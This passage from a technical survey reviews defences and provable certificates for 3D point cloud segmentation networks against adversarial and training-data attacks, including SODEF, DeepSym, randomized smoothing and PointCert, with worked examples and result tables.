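One way to separate classes is to fix their directions in advance. *3D-ANC* (2025) replaces the last layer of an object classifier with an equiangular tight frame, a set of fixed vectors, one per class, spaced as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is −1/(C − 1). Two vectors point in opposite directions, but the 19 needed for SemanticKITTI would be only about 93 degrees apart. The method raised the accuracy of the classifier DGCNN from 27.2% to 80.9%, compared with 46.9% for the best competing defence. In a segmentation network,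 a frame like this would separate pedestrians from other classes as widely as it separates road, but *3D-ANC* only classifies whole objects.

### SODEF and stable equilibrium points

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduces SODEF, a defence for image classifiers that tries to undo small changes to the features. Its main component is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). A residual layer adds a correction f(z) to the features z. A neural ODE applies such corrections continuously:

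dz/dt = f(z)

The features start at z(0), the output of an ordinary feature extractor, and a numerical solver computes their path until time T. A point where f(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because features there do not move. It is stable if features that start nearby move towards it.

The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. If −1 represents road and 1 represents pedestrian, a pedestrian point whose feature starts at 0.6 flows towards 1. If an attacker lowers the starting value to 0.2, the feature still flows towards 1, and by time 5 it is less than 0.001 from where it would have been without the attack. But if the attacker lowers the starting value to −0.1, the feature flows to −1, and the network labels the pedestrian as road with high confidence.

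The flow in this example never crosses zero, so if the last layer puts the class boundary at zero, the ODE alone changes no labels. It can help only if training also teaches the feature extractor to start clean points well inside the correct region, that is, with a large margin.

SODEF's training loss encourages three properties at the starting features of each training image:

- f(z(0)) is close to zero, so the features start near an equilibrium.
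- The diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f, are negative.
- Each diagonal entry is larger in size than the other entries in its row added together.

The last two properties guarantee that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, which makes an equilibrium stable. SODEF also uses a fixed last layer that spreads the classes as far apart as possible, much like the frame in *3D-ANC*.

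The three properties cannot hold exactly for every input. Features next to a stable equilibrium of this kind move towards it, so they cannot be equilibria themselves. Because the features of real images vary continuously, most of them can only lie near an equilibrium.

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, object that SODEF pulls an attacked image back to the features of its own clean version, when keeping it in the region of the right class would be enough. Their network, Zubov-Net, learns one function per class that is zero at the class's equilibrium and positive elsewhere. These functions serve as the classifier, and a loss term pushes the regions they define apart. They too tested only images.

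SODEF's results show one warning sign of gradient obfuscation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 55.6% under PGD but 34% under a transfer attack. The SODEF paper suggests gradient masking, another name for the effect, as the reason. The example above shows how this can happen. At a starting value of 0.6, a small change to the start shrinks by a factor of about 5,000 by time 5, and the gradient that the attacker computes through the ODE shrinks by the same factor. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not stop it, but when the gradient is that small, small errors in the solver can flip its sign.

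### SA-SODEF and room for larger classes

Hong (2025), in *Enhancing robustness of point cloud semantic segmentation against adversarial attacks*, a master's dissertation at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, adapted SODEF to point clouds. Hong argues that SODEF handles data with very uneven class sizes poorly. The new version, SA-SODEF, adds a trainable layer, so that the arrangement of the equilibria can follow the features that the extractor produces. It also adds a term to the loss based on the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well a point fits into its class:

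s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the mean distance from the point's features to those of its own class, and b is the mean distance to those of the nearest other class. If a = 1 and b = 4, then s = 0.75. If a = 2 and b = 1, the point lies closer to another class than to its own, and s = −0.5.

Hong tested SA-SODEF on two urban-scene datasets, Semantic Urban Meshes and Hessigheim 3D, and found that it consistently resisted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) better than SODEF. FGSM computes the gradient once and changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Resisting such a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness, especially for a defence that can make gradients unreliable. A one-step attack also made the median version of PointNet look far more robust than it was. A stronger test of SA-SODEF would include at least a many-step attack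 through the ODE solver and adversarial samples transferred from a network without the ODE.

Hong attributes the improvement to giving larger classes proportionally larger areas of the feature space. This makes sense because buildings and vegetation vary more than cars, so their features spread more widely, and squeezing them into a small area would cause mistakes even on clean scans.

The extra room may come from small classes. Suppose the centres of the road and pedestrian features are 10 units apart. If the boundary is halfway between them, an attacker has to move a typical point of either class by 5 units. If the boundary is 9 units from the road centre and 1 unit from the pedestrian centre, the attacker has to move a typical road point by 9 units but a typical pedestrian point by only 1. In a scene with 900 road points and 100 pedestrian points, an attack that moves every feature by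 3 units would then misclassify every pedestrian point but leave accuracy at 90%.

Averaging the silhouette coefficient over all points has the same bias, because the 900 road points count nine times as much as the 100 pedestrian points. Averaging within each class first would remove this bias. Semantic Urban Meshes and Hessigheim 3D can't be used to measure how much the segmentation of pedestrians would worsen, since neither dataset has a pedestrian class. A test on SemanticKITTI or SemanticPOSS could measure this if it reported the IoU of every class and included attempts to hide individual people.

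### DeepSym and sorting-based pooling

DeepSym changes how a network combines the features of many points. Sun and colleagues, who also broke DUP-Net, traced the poor results of adversarial training on PointNet to the network's pooling step, which takes the maximum of each feature over all points. During training, the gradient for each feature reaches only one of 1,024 points, so the network learns nothing from the others.

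Summing the features instead sends a gradient to every point but gives altered points the same weight as the others. Taking the median makes the attack used in training progress so slowly that it fails to find the worst samples within a few steps.

DeepSym works in three steps:

1. A linear layer recombines each point's features. Without this layer, many features would be exactly zero, and their order after sorting would be unstable.
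2. For each feature, the network sorts the values of all points from largest to smallest. The result does not depend on the order of the points in the list.
3. A small five-layer network, the same one for every feature, turns the sorted list into a single number.

With a single layer, the last step would be a weighted sum of the sorted values. Suppose a feature has the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at four points. The maximum is 0.9, and the sum with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.62. If an attacker raises the third value from 0.2 to 1.5, the maximum rises by 0.6 and the weighted sum, after sorting again, by 0.4. But if the attacker raises all four values by 0.1, both rise by 0.1. Sorting alone therefore gives little protection against an attack that moves every point. Its main benefit is that adversarial training can adjust the weights using all the points.

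Sun and colleagues trained PointNet on ModelNet40 with seven-step PGD and tested it against 200-step PGD, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. PMA is a form of attention, which learns a weight for each point. FSPool and SoftPool are earlier sorting methods.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| PMA | 73.9% | 25.4% |
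| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

DeepSym doubled accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy. It also raised accuracy under attack for two other classifiers, from 21.8% with max pooling to 26.9% for DeepSets and from 21.5% to 31.4% for DSS.

DeepSym's best-known result, 47.0%, comes from a different training set-up. Sun and colleagues used 20 attack steps instead of seven and stopped rotating the training objects at random, which made the task easier. PointNet with max pooling reached 18.5% under the same conditions, so most of the difference between the two networks comes from DeepSym. The DeepSym network still misclassified more than half of the objects under attack.

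The evidence against gradient obfuscation is better for DeepSym than for SODEF. Three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries per object left DeepSym with an accuracy of 72% to 73%, while every white-box attack reduced it further. DeepSym increased PointNet's running time from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds per object and about doubled its memory use.

### Local pooling in segmentation networks

Sun and colleagues tested DeepSym only on classifiers. The argument against the maximum applies more strongly to some segmentation networks than to others. It is strongest for PointNet, whose maximum over the whole block made it vulnerable to the cardboard that Zhu and colleagues placed near a parked car. A learned weighting of sorted values could limit how far a few new points change the result, as in the example with four values, but the network would learn such weights only if its training included added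 points.

In a PointNet++ group of 32 points, the gradient for each feature reaches one point in 32, a much larger share than PointNet's one in 1,024. Each point also has its own label, and PointNet++ passes features from earlier levels directly to later ones, so a point can receive a gradient even if it never supplies a maximum. The training problem that Sun and colleagues found should therefore be milder in PointNet++, and replacing the maximum may improve robustness less than it did in PointNet.

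RandLA-Net already replaces the maximum with learned weights, a form of attention. In the tests on classifiers, attention performed about as well as a plain sum under adversarial training. It was more robust than the maximum but less accurate on clean objects, and sorting did better on both counts. RandLA-Net is a natural place to try sorting because its groups always contain 16 neighbours, and sorting 16 numbers takes little time. A scan of 100,000 points would still require 100,000 sorted lists for every feature in the first layer, so the running time measured on single objects does not apply to scans.

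Local pooling also limits how much any such change can help. An attacker who moves every point in a small group changes all the values in the sorted list. In a classifier, the other regions of the object may outweigh that group, but in segmentation a pedestrian's label may depend on only a few groups.

### Attacks on the training data

The defences so far assume that the training data are sound, and unsupervised domain adaptation depends heavily on this assumption. It trains a network on labelled source scans, which are often synthetic because a simulator provides correct labels automatically. The network then adapts to unlabelled target scans by predicting their labels and training on its more confident predictions, known as pseudo-labels. If someone has tampered with the source data, the errors can spread to the pseudo-labels.

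Li and colleagues made their tampered dataset, AdvSynLiDAR, from SynLiDAR, a collection of 198,396 synthetic scans. They did not separately measure the effects of the moved points and the false labels, so it is unclear which does more damage.

Their defence, the Adversarial Adaptation Framework, has two main parts. The first is a loss for the initial training on source scans:

L = λ · L_KPS + (1 − λ) · L_SD

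L_SD is the soft Dice loss, which measures the overlap between predicted and true points of each class, much as IoU does. L_KPS requires a margin between the score of the correct class and the other scores, and the margin is larger for smaller classes. SA-SODEF does the opposite, giving larger classes more room. An automatic search adjusts the weight λ during training.

The second part is a decoder that rebuilds the scans during adaptation. It produces a coarse cloud, completes it, and then adds detail. Li and colleagues train the decoder by adding random noise to clean source scans and having it restore the originals. The defender therefore needs some source scans with trustworthy geometry, even if their labels are unreliable. The framework also updates the pseudo-labels using confident predictions at neighbouring points.

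The next table separates the effects of the two parts. The columns marked "5% clean" show results after training the last two layers further on clean source data amounting to 5% of the source. All values are mIoU in per cent, and some differ by up to 0.3 points from the main results in the same paper.

| Defence | SemanticKITTI | SemanticKITTI, 5% clean | SemanticPOSS | SemanticPOSS, 5% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
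| None | 15.28 | 26.17 | 27.75 | 35.66 |
| Long-tail loss | 22.53 | 26.24 | 28.11 | 35.81 |
| Decoder and pseudo-label update | 20.07 | 26.43 | 30.14 | 36.45 |
| Both | 22.78 | 26.89 | 30.30 | 37.60 |

The headline gains of 11.61 points on SemanticKITTI and 9.85 on SemanticPOSS compare the network with no defence and no clean data to the network with both. The clean data alone provide 10.89 and 7.91 of those points, so the rest of the framework adds only 0.72 and 1.94. A team that can verify a small part of its training data should probably start by doing that. The framework is more useful when no clean labels exist.

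Li and colleagues justify the larger margins by observing that rare classes suffer less from the attack. Their results support this only in part. On SemanticKITTI, IoU fell from 38.2% to 33.3% for poles, but from 27.0% to 4.2% for bicyclists and from 30.7% to 6.0% for motorcycles.

The framework did not help all rare classes either. It raised the IoU for bicyclists to 19.8%, but the largest gain was for vegetation, which rose from 35.9% to 61.2%. A simpler method, selecting 90% of the source classes during adaptation without the framework, gave higher IoUs for pedestrians (20.7% compared with 14.3% with the framework), bicyclists (28.8% compared with 19.8%) and motorcyclists (15.5% compared with 7.7%). On SemanticPOSS, the framework did slightly better than the simpler method for pedestrians and about four points better for riders.

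None of these figures measures resistance to run-time attacks, because the target test scans were clean. An attacker who tampers with training data wants the finished network to make mistakes on ordinary scans, while a run-time attacker leaves the network alone and looks for a change to one scan that misleads it. A network can learn the right labels from tampered data and still be as sensitive to a 5-centimetre change as any other network.

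### Class overlap and attacks on the target scans

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Aware Feature Learning for Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation*, studied the run-time attack in the same kind of adaptation. They trained on the original SynLiDAR and attacked the SemanticPOSS scans used for testing. They noticed that the attack makes the features of different classes overlap, so they designed their defence to separate the classes.

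One module of the defence is an invertible network that translates features between the source and target domains. Because the network can reverse the translation, it preserves the structure of the target features. A loss term penalises overlap between classes. The other module is a memory bank that stores several typical feature vectors for each class. Training moves each point's features towards the stored vectors of its own class and away from those of other classes.

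The table shows mIoU and the IoU of four classes, in per cent. CosMix is the adaptation method without the defence, and the attack is ten-step PGD at strength 0.10, the highest of four.

| Network | mIoU | Building | Car | Rider | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosMix, no attack | 41.12 | 66.47 | 38.19 | 51.39 | 56.44 |
| CosMix, PGD | 31.93 | 42.75 | 30.33 | 39.76 | 46.33 |
| With invertible network, PGD | 35.12 | 47.78 | 34.46 | 42.29 | 46.61 |
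| With both modules, PGD | 37.81 | 65.75 | 37.37 | 45.84 | 48.43 |

The full defence raised the mIoU under attack by 5.9 points. Chen and colleagues claim a maximum improvement of 14.3%, but this is the difference between two relative losses. Under attack, CosMix scored 22.35% and the defended network 8.05% below CosMix's clean score.

Buildings account for almost a third of the gain in mIoU. Their IoU returned nearly to its value without an attack, whereas IoU for people recovered only 2.1 of the 10.1 points lost. Chen and colleagues note that the features of very rare points remain poorly separated and suspect that their downsampling is partly responsible. A sparse scan contains few points per person from which to learn a typical feature vector, so a defence based on class separation may work least well for sparsely sampled classes, which most need protection.

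The defence lowered the mIoU only slightly on clean scans, from 41.12% to 40.91%. It also made little difference in bad weather. When the network adapted from SemanticKITTI to SemanticSTF, a dataset recorded in snow, fog and rain, the mIoU rose from 30.12% to 30.37%.

A stronger attack was probably possible. The one used ran for only ten steps, and at a strength of 0.03 it lowered CosMix's mIoU by less than one point. Chen and colleagues also tried an iterative version of FGSM, but its results are within 0.1 points of PGD's, so it hardly counts as a second test. CosMix normally uses a MinkUNet, and transferred samples have already proved stronger than a direct attack on that network. Tests with transferred samples and longer runs of PGD would show how much of the improvement is real.

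Neither defence has been tested against both kinds of attacker. Researchers could train the overlap-aware network on AdvSynLiDAR and, in a separate experiment, attack the target scans of a network trained with the Adversarial Adaptation Framework. Both defences adapt CosMix, and their papers report results on SemanticPOSS, so much of the software and data already exists.

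## Provable guarantees for point labels

Researchers tested all the defences so far by attacking them, so a stronger attack could still defeat any of them. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can give a point a different label, even if the change comes from an adaptive attack or one that nobody has invented yet. But the limit is usually small, accuracy drops, or the computation takes much longer. So far, certificates for point labels cover only the segmentation of single objects into parts.

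### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label. If an attacker moves the points slightly, the noisy copies of the attacked cloud are statistically similar to those of the clean cloud, so each label's share of the copies can change only by a limited amount. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this method from classification to segmentation. Their algorithm, SegCertify, works in five steps:

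1. It makes a few copies of the cloud, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and runs the network on each copy. Each point's most common label becomes its candidate.
2. It makes n new noisy copies and counts how often each point receives its candidate label.
3. For each point, it tests whether the candidate's true share, over all possible noise, exceeds a threshold τ. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the true share were only τ.
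4. It makes the tests stricter to allow for the number of points.
5. It returns the candidate label for each point that passes and abstains on the others.

Suppose τ is 0.75 and n is 1,000. A point labeled "seat" in 900 copies passes easily, but one labeled "seat" in 770 copies does not. Although 77% is above the threshold, a true share of 75% would produce a count at least that high about 8% of the time.

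Step 4 is necessary because errors add up. If each test had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, a cloud of 2,048 points could contain about two false certificates. SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If N is the number of points and α is the allowed chance of any false certificate in the cloud, the correction compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With α = 0.001 and 2,048 points, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0000005.

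Larger clouds need only slightly more copies to meet this stricter standard. If each point receives the same label in every copy and τ is 0.75, 51 copies are enough for 2,048 points and 65 for 100,000. Raising τ to 0.99 has a much larger effect, requiring at least 1,446 copies for the smaller cloud.

Abstaining prevents a few unstable points from spoiling the result for the whole cloud. Fischer and colleagues also tried two simpler methods without abstaining. One treats the list of labels as a single class, so changing one point's label changes the class. The other certifies every point separately and uses the smallest radius, which fails if even one point is unstable.

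### The size of the guarantee

The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674, because 75% of a normal distribution lies below 0.674 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 · 0.674 ≈ 0.169.

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between two labels in the space of all coordinates. If 75% of the noisy copies fall on the "seat" side, the boundary is 0.674σ from the clean cloud. An attacker has to move the cloud that far to reduce the share to 50%, at which point another label could become the prediction.

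The radius limits the Euclidean length of the combined changes to all points. One point may move by up to 0.169 if the others stay still. If all 2,048 points in one of Fischer and colleagues' clouds move the same distance, the limit for each is only 0.169/√2,048 ≈ 0.0037. In a cloud of 1,024 points, it would be 0.0053.

Fischer and colleagues scale each object so that its farthest point is at distance 1 from the centre. For a chair whose farthest point is 50 centimetres from the centre, the guarantee holds if one point moves up to 8.4 centimetres or if all 2,048 points move up to 1.9 millimetres each. The noise added to this chair has a standard deviation of 12.5 centimetres in each coordinate, which is larger than either movement.

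The guarantee is also weaker than Fischer and colleagues' theorem suggests. They state that a certified point's output stays the same under any change within the radius, but they prove only that its most common label does. Suppose a point receives the label "seat" in 90% of noisy copies. A change of length 0.169 could reduce this share to 73%. "Seat" would still have the majority but fall below the 75% threshold, so SegCertify would abstain. An attacker within the radius therefore cannot make SegCertify return a wrong label for this point, except with the small probability α. The attacker may still be able to make it return no label, so a vehicle would need a safe way to handle such points.

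### Results on object parts

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 objects from ShapeNet-Part, using PointNet++. They trained the network on noisy clouds and ran it three times on every noisy copy because it samples points at random. The table shows results for σ = 0.25. Some versions of the network also receive each point's surface normal. Abstentions count as errors in the accuracy figures.

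| Threshold τ | Radius | Movement per point if all move equally | Accuracy / abstentions, coordinates only | Accuracy / abstentions, with normals | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | – | – | 81% / 0% | 86% / 0% | 0.6 s |
| 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.0037 | 62% / 32% | 78% / 16% | 54 s |
| 0.85 | 0.259 | 0.0057 | 52% / 44% | 71% / 25% | 54 s |
| 0.95 | 0.411 | 0.0091 | 41% / 56% | 62% / 35% | 497 s |
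| 0.99 | 0.582 | 0.0129 | 20% / 78% | 39% / 60% | 497 s |

A network trained without noise reached 90% accuracy with coordinates only and 91% with normals. Training on noise therefore lowered accuracy by nine percentage points with coordinates only, and certification at τ = 0.75 lowered it by another 19. At that threshold, 6% of points received a wrong but certified label, which is possible because a certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

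The results with normals are probably too favourable. Fischer and colleagues added noise only to the positions, so the guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change the normals. For scanned objects, software usually computes the normals from the positions, so moving the points would also change the normals.

Adding noise can be a better way to enlarge the radius than raising the threshold. With σ = 0.5, τ = 0.85 and coordinates only, the radius was 0.518 and accuracy was 41%. Using σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95 gave the same accuracy but a smaller radius, and took about nine times as long.

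Certification worked much better on photographs. On Cityscapes images processed at half resolution, SegCertify reached 88% accuracy with 6% abstentions at the same radius of about 0.17, using 100 noisy copies instead of 1,000. The same network without a certificate was 89% accurate. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise can move a 3D point to another part of the object, where a different label is correct. If noise moves a point from a chair's seat to its leg, for example, the network should change the label. In a photograph, noise changes a pixel's colour but not its position.

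For point clouds, Fischer and colleagues report accuracy but not per-part IoU, so it is unclear whether small parts, such as thin chair legs, account for most of the abstentions.

### Guarantees against rotation

SegCertify certifies a smoothed version of the network, with a small chance of error. 3DCertify, which Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, developed for PointNet, certifies the original network with certainty. Its main use is to prove that turning an object does not change its labels:

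1. It computes bounds on every point's coordinates over all angles in a given range.
2. It carries these bounds through the network layer by layer to obtain bounds on the scores of each class.
3. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere within the bounds, no angle in the range can change the label.

The bounds have to be tight, because loose ones include clouds that no rotation could produce. If a point at x = 1, y = 0 turns by up to 5 degrees in either direction, its y coordinate lies between −0.087 and 0.087. Using such an interval for every coordinate ignores that all points turn by the same angle, so the network would also have to withstand one chair leg turning left while another turns right. 3DCertify instead bounds each coordinate between two linear functions of the angle θ, which keeps the bounds for different points linked. In this example, y lies between θ − 0.0003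 and θ + 0.0003, with θ in radians.

Lorenz and colleagues calculate these linear bounds in two ways. DeepG3D uses sampling and optimisation. Taylor3D uses derivatives and is much faster, taking 65 milliseconds rather than 65 seconds for a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation.

PointNet's maximum over all points also makes the verifier's bounds less precise. Suppose y = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. An earlier verifier used only the constant upper bound y ≤ 1. 3DCertify uses y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which is lower whenever x₂ is below 1. It computes such bounds for groups of up to ten values and combines the groups until all the points are covered.

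For part segmentation, Lorenz and colleagues used a PointNet on objects with 64 points each, rotated around the vertical axis. Of the points that the network labelled correctly, DeepG3D certified 96.6% for rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction and 95.7% for up to 10 degrees. Using separate intervals for each coordinate certified only 44.1% and 32.2%, respectively. With 1,024 points per object, 3DCertify still certified 95.5% of the correctly labelled points at 5 degrees.

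Smoothing can cover larger rotations if the noise consists of random angles instead of random movements. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) used this method on the same task and certified the correct label for 87.8% of all points at 5 degrees, 86.1% at 10 degrees and 70.8% for any rotation around the vertical axis. It lists DeepG3D's result at 5 degrees as 85.7%, which differs from the figure Lorenz and colleagues report because they count only the points labelled correctly before rotation.

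Rotations around several axes are harder to certify. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests on whole-object classification, 3DCertify certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees around the vertical axis, but only 58.7% for rotations of up to 5 degrees around all three axes. They also cite an attack that succeeded on 95% of objects using three-axis rotations of at most 2.81 degrees, so certifying ordinary networks for much larger three-axis rotations may be impossible.

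Fischer and colleagues also report a certificate for three-axis rotation. It gave 69% accuracy on object parts at a radius of 0.085 (about 4.9 degrees if the angles are in radians). This result is doubtful because the simple radius formula requires two successive rotations to equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. That is true around a fixed axis, but Chu and colleagues point out that it is not true around different axes. They describe Fischer and colleagues' certificate as covering only a fixed axis.

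### Provable training for small movements

Rotation moves all points together, but most of the attacks in earlier sections move each point separately. Lorenz and colleagues tested 3DCertify against these per-point movements on ModelNet40 objects, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 1% of an object's size. The second number in each table cell is the share of correctly classified objects that 3DCertify could certify.

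| Training | 64 points: accuracy / certified | 256 points: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% / 0.0% | 86.1% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial (one-step attack) | 84.4% / 22.2% | 85.6% / 3.2% |
| Provable | 77.6% / 91.4% | 79.1% / 84.7% |

Provable training computes bounds on the network's outputs for every perturbation within the budget and trains the network so that the correct class scores highest everywhere within those bounds. Adversarial training uses only the samples that its attack finds, so a network trained this way can resist many attacks and still be very hard to certify.

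With 2,048 points, provable training gave an accuracy of 77.4%, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects. The certificates allow each coordinate to change by up to 0.01, regardless of how many other points move. This is more than twice the distance that SegCertify allows at a radius of 0.169 when all points move equally. The result applies only to classification, and Lorenz and colleagues report no such test for part labels. PointNet segmentation would be a natural next step, since 3DCertify already handles PointNet. However, the researchers removed the network's T-Nets, small networks that align the input and improve accuracy, because current methods cannot bound their outputs efficiently.

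### Added and deleted points

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise requires a fixed number of points, so it does not cover attackers who add or delete them. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead classifies small random subsets of an object and outputs the most common label. If the attacker changes only a few points, most subsets contain none of the changed points.

Suppose an attacker changes 30 of an object's 1,024 points, and each subset has 16 points. The chance that a subset contains no changed point is about (994/1,024)¹⁶ ≈ 62%. The other 38% of subsets might all switch from the correct label to the runner-up, which would reduce the correct label's lead by 76 percentage points. If its lead was larger than that, the attack can't change the result. On ModelNet40, PointGuard certified the correct class for 69.7% of objects when an attacker could change any 30 points. An ordinary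 PointNet scored 0% under an actual attack of that size.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the randomness. They apply a hash function, which turns a point's coordinates into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates. The number assigns the point to one of 400 separate subsets. An added or deleted point affects one subset, while a changed point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. If M₁ subsets vote for the winning label and M₂ for the runner-up, then, apart from ties, the result is safe against

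t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂) / (2c)⌋

altered points, where c is 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for changes. With 300 votes against 60, the attacker can add 120 points or change 60 without affecting the result.

PointCert certified the correct class for 79% of ModelNet40 objects when an attacker could alter 50 of 10,000 points, while PointGuard certified none. The comparison depends on PointGuard's subset size, which Zhang and colleagues set to 256 points to match PointCert's accuracy on clean objects. About 72% of 256-point subsets contain at least one of 50 changed points, compared with about 8% of 16-point subsets.

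Neither PointCert nor PointGuard directly gives a label to every point. Each PointCert subset has only about 25 points, which may be enough to recognise a chair, but each point belongs to a single subset and so receives one label, too few for a vote. In PointGuard, a point can appear in several random subsets, but each subset contains 16 of the 1,024 points, so a given point appears in only 1.6% of them. If the attacker has moved that point, every subset that could label it includes it in its moved position.

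Each subset could label the whole scene by copying its labels to the nearest missing points, but this remedy would fail for small objects. If PointCert divided a scan of 100,000 points into 400 subsets, a pedestrian with 50 points would appear in at most 50 of them, and the other 350 or more would probably vote for the road or a wall. With ten subsets, each would contain about five of the pedestrian's points, but even a unanimous vote would be safe against only five added points.

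Voting also works poorly when an attacker moves every point slightly, because every subset then contains altered points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) addresses this with FreqCert, which groups points by how strongly they respond to different frequencies of the object's shape. Small movements should then change the groups only gradually. Points still move within unchanged groups, so the guarantee also depends on the classifier giving most groups the same label as before. FreqCert classifies whole objects and does not certify point labels.

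### From objects to whole scenes

No published certificate appears to cover the segmentation of a whole room or LiDAR scan. *COMMIT* (2024) comes closest for vehicles. It certifies the robustness of multi-sensor systems to semantic attacks such as rotation.

SegCertify could in principle run on scenes, because its proof applies to any network, but the main difficulty is the size of the cloud. If each of 100,000 points moves by 1 centimetre, the Euclidean length of the whole change is 0.01 · √100,000 ≈ 3.2 metres. With τ = 0.75, certifying a radius that large requires noise with a standard deviation of 4.7 metres, which would scatter every object in a street.

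Defending against a smaller attack requires less noise. If an attacker moves only the 50 points of a pedestrian, each by 5 centimetres, the combined change has a length of 35 centimetres. With τ = 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres would be enough. Even this much noise would blur a kerb into the road, and the certificate would not cover an attacker who also moves many of the surrounding points.

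In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) build networks for segmenting photographs with a known Lipschitz constant L. If the correct class leads by a margin m at a pixel, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below m/(√2 · L) can alter that pixel's label. Computing this bound takes one run of the network. They report certificates in under 0.1 seconds for Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than smoothing.

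Their method also accounts for the attacker having one budget for the whole image. Suppose five pixels each have a certified radius of 0.2 and the budget is 0.3. No single pixel is guaranteed to keep its label, but the attacker can change several labels only if the sum of their squared radii stays within the squared budget, 0.3² = 0.09. Two pixels use 2 · 0.2² = 0.08, and a third would exceed the limit. At least three pixels therefore keep their labels, although the certificate doesn't identify which three. The same calculation can cover a chosen set of pixels, so a test could measure how many of a pedestrian's labels are guaranteed not to change.

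Range-view networks are the best candidates for this method because they process scans as images. The certificate would cover bounded changes to the range image, but it would not directly cover bounded movements in 3D, because a tiny sideways shift can put a point in another pixel. Point-based networks such as PointNet++ and RandLA-Net are harder to adapt because a tiny movement can change which points are a point's nearest neighbours. The features then jump, so the network as a whole may have no finite Lipschitz constant. PointNet avoids this problem because it takes a maximum over a fixed set of points.

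*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing (2024)* extends SegCertify so that it can return a broader class instead of abstaining. If a LiDAR point's label switched between car and truck, for example, a similar method could certify the point as a vehicle. This would not help if the label switched between pedestrian and road.

### Certified changes and real attacks

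The table compares the attacks from earlier sections with the closest certificates.

| Attack | Closest certificate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Changed colours | Smoothing for photographs (Fischer and colleagues) | No results for coloured point clouds |
| Moved points | Smoothing for object parts (Fischer and colleagues) | Allowed movement per point shrinks as the cloud grows |
| Altered range images | Lipschitz networks for photographs (Massena and colleagues) | No results for LiDAR |
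| Objects placed by the road | Voting for classifiers (Liu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | No labels for individual points |
| Fully generated scans | None | No original scan from which to measure a change |

Colour may be easier to certify than position, since noise in the colours does not move a point to another surface. But the unbounded colour attack by Xu and colleagues made changes with a reported size of 4.30 on ResGCN-28. Certifying a radius that large requires σ ≈ 1.85 even with τ = 0.99, for colour values between 0 and 1. If the reported size is a squared distance, σ would still have to be about 0.9. Either amount of noise would hide nearly all the colour information.

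Objects placed by the road can also exceed the limits of voting. A piece of cardboard 50 centimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres covers about 14 points in each row of a scan with 0.2-degree steps. Four rows add 56 points, more than the 50 altered points in PointCert's main result. The cardboard also removes points by blocking the laser from reaching whatever is behind it.

A certificate applies only to the scan it was computed for, so a vehicle would need a new one for every scan. A Lipschitz network might manage this at ten scans per second, but SegCertify took 54 seconds for an object of 2,048 points. Running SegCertify on recorded scans beforehand would not protect the vehicle on the road, because its guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, and the vehicle would have to repeat that vote for every new scan.

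## Checks around the network in vehicles and robots

The defences described so far are meant to keep the labels correct. A check is meant to detect when the network's input or output is wrong, without changing the network. It compares the input or output with something the attacker may not control, such as earlier scans, the physics of the sensor or a second sensor. A check's detection rate is the share of attacked scans or objects that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones that do.

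Researchers designed most of these checks for object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles and people. The usual threat is LiDAR spoofing, in which an attacker fires laser pulses into the sensor to make it record points where there is nothing. Only two of the checks below have results for segmentation, and both work on camera images.

### Overlapping crops

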